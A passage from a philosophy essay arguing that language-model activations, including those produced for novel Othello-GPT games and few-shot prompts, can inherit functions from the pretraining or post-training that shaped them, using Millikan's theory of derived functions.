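A more promising reply does not require selection in the forward pass. Pretraining selected the procedure that produces the activations, and the activations could inherit functions from that procedure. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* credits Millikan with the proposal that a new item can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. Suppose that evolution favoured a mechanism in a lizard's skin because it matched the skin to the ground. If the lizard turns pink on a pink towel, the pink has the function of matching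 the towel, even though none of the lizard's ancestors were that colour. Turning green there would be a malfunction.

When Othello-GPT processes a game that nobody has played before, its activations encode a board position that never occurred in training. It would be odd to say that these activations represent nothing until some further process selects them. If training gave the model's way of encoding boards the function of tracking them, then the activations for the new game have the function of tracking that game's board. By the same reasoning, activations that a model computes from a new few-shot prompt can have functions, even though the model computes them only once.

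On this reply, the prompt, like the towel, determines which state the mechanism produces, but the mechanism's history gives that state its function. A list of capitals would therefore give no content to the activations of a duplicate model that was never trained, and the prompt is no longer an independent source of grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière may accept this, since their 2025 version discusses in-context learning as part of the argument from pretraining.

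In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, every training problem used a rule from the fixed set, so solving problems with new rules never improved the network's score. The ability to solve them could therefore be a by-product of what pretraining selected the procedure for, as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood. Wurgaft and colleagues' explanation adds to the worry, because it attributes the general method's success partly to its simplicity, which is not an effect of using it on new problems. A defender can answer that training kept the procedure because it predicted labels from examples, and that this description covers new rules as well as old ones. The answer seems fair, since the lizard's mechanism also works on colours that its ancestors never met. But the function it describes is predicting labels, and the procedure can fulfil that function equally well when the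 labels are false.

Post-training could give a model's procedure for using examples the function of producing true answers, if judges or automatic checks rewarded true answers to prompts that contain examples. The model's activations would inherit this function. Answering "Darkhan" for the capital of Mongolia would then be an error even after three falsely labelled examples, because the standard would come from post-training and not from the prompt.
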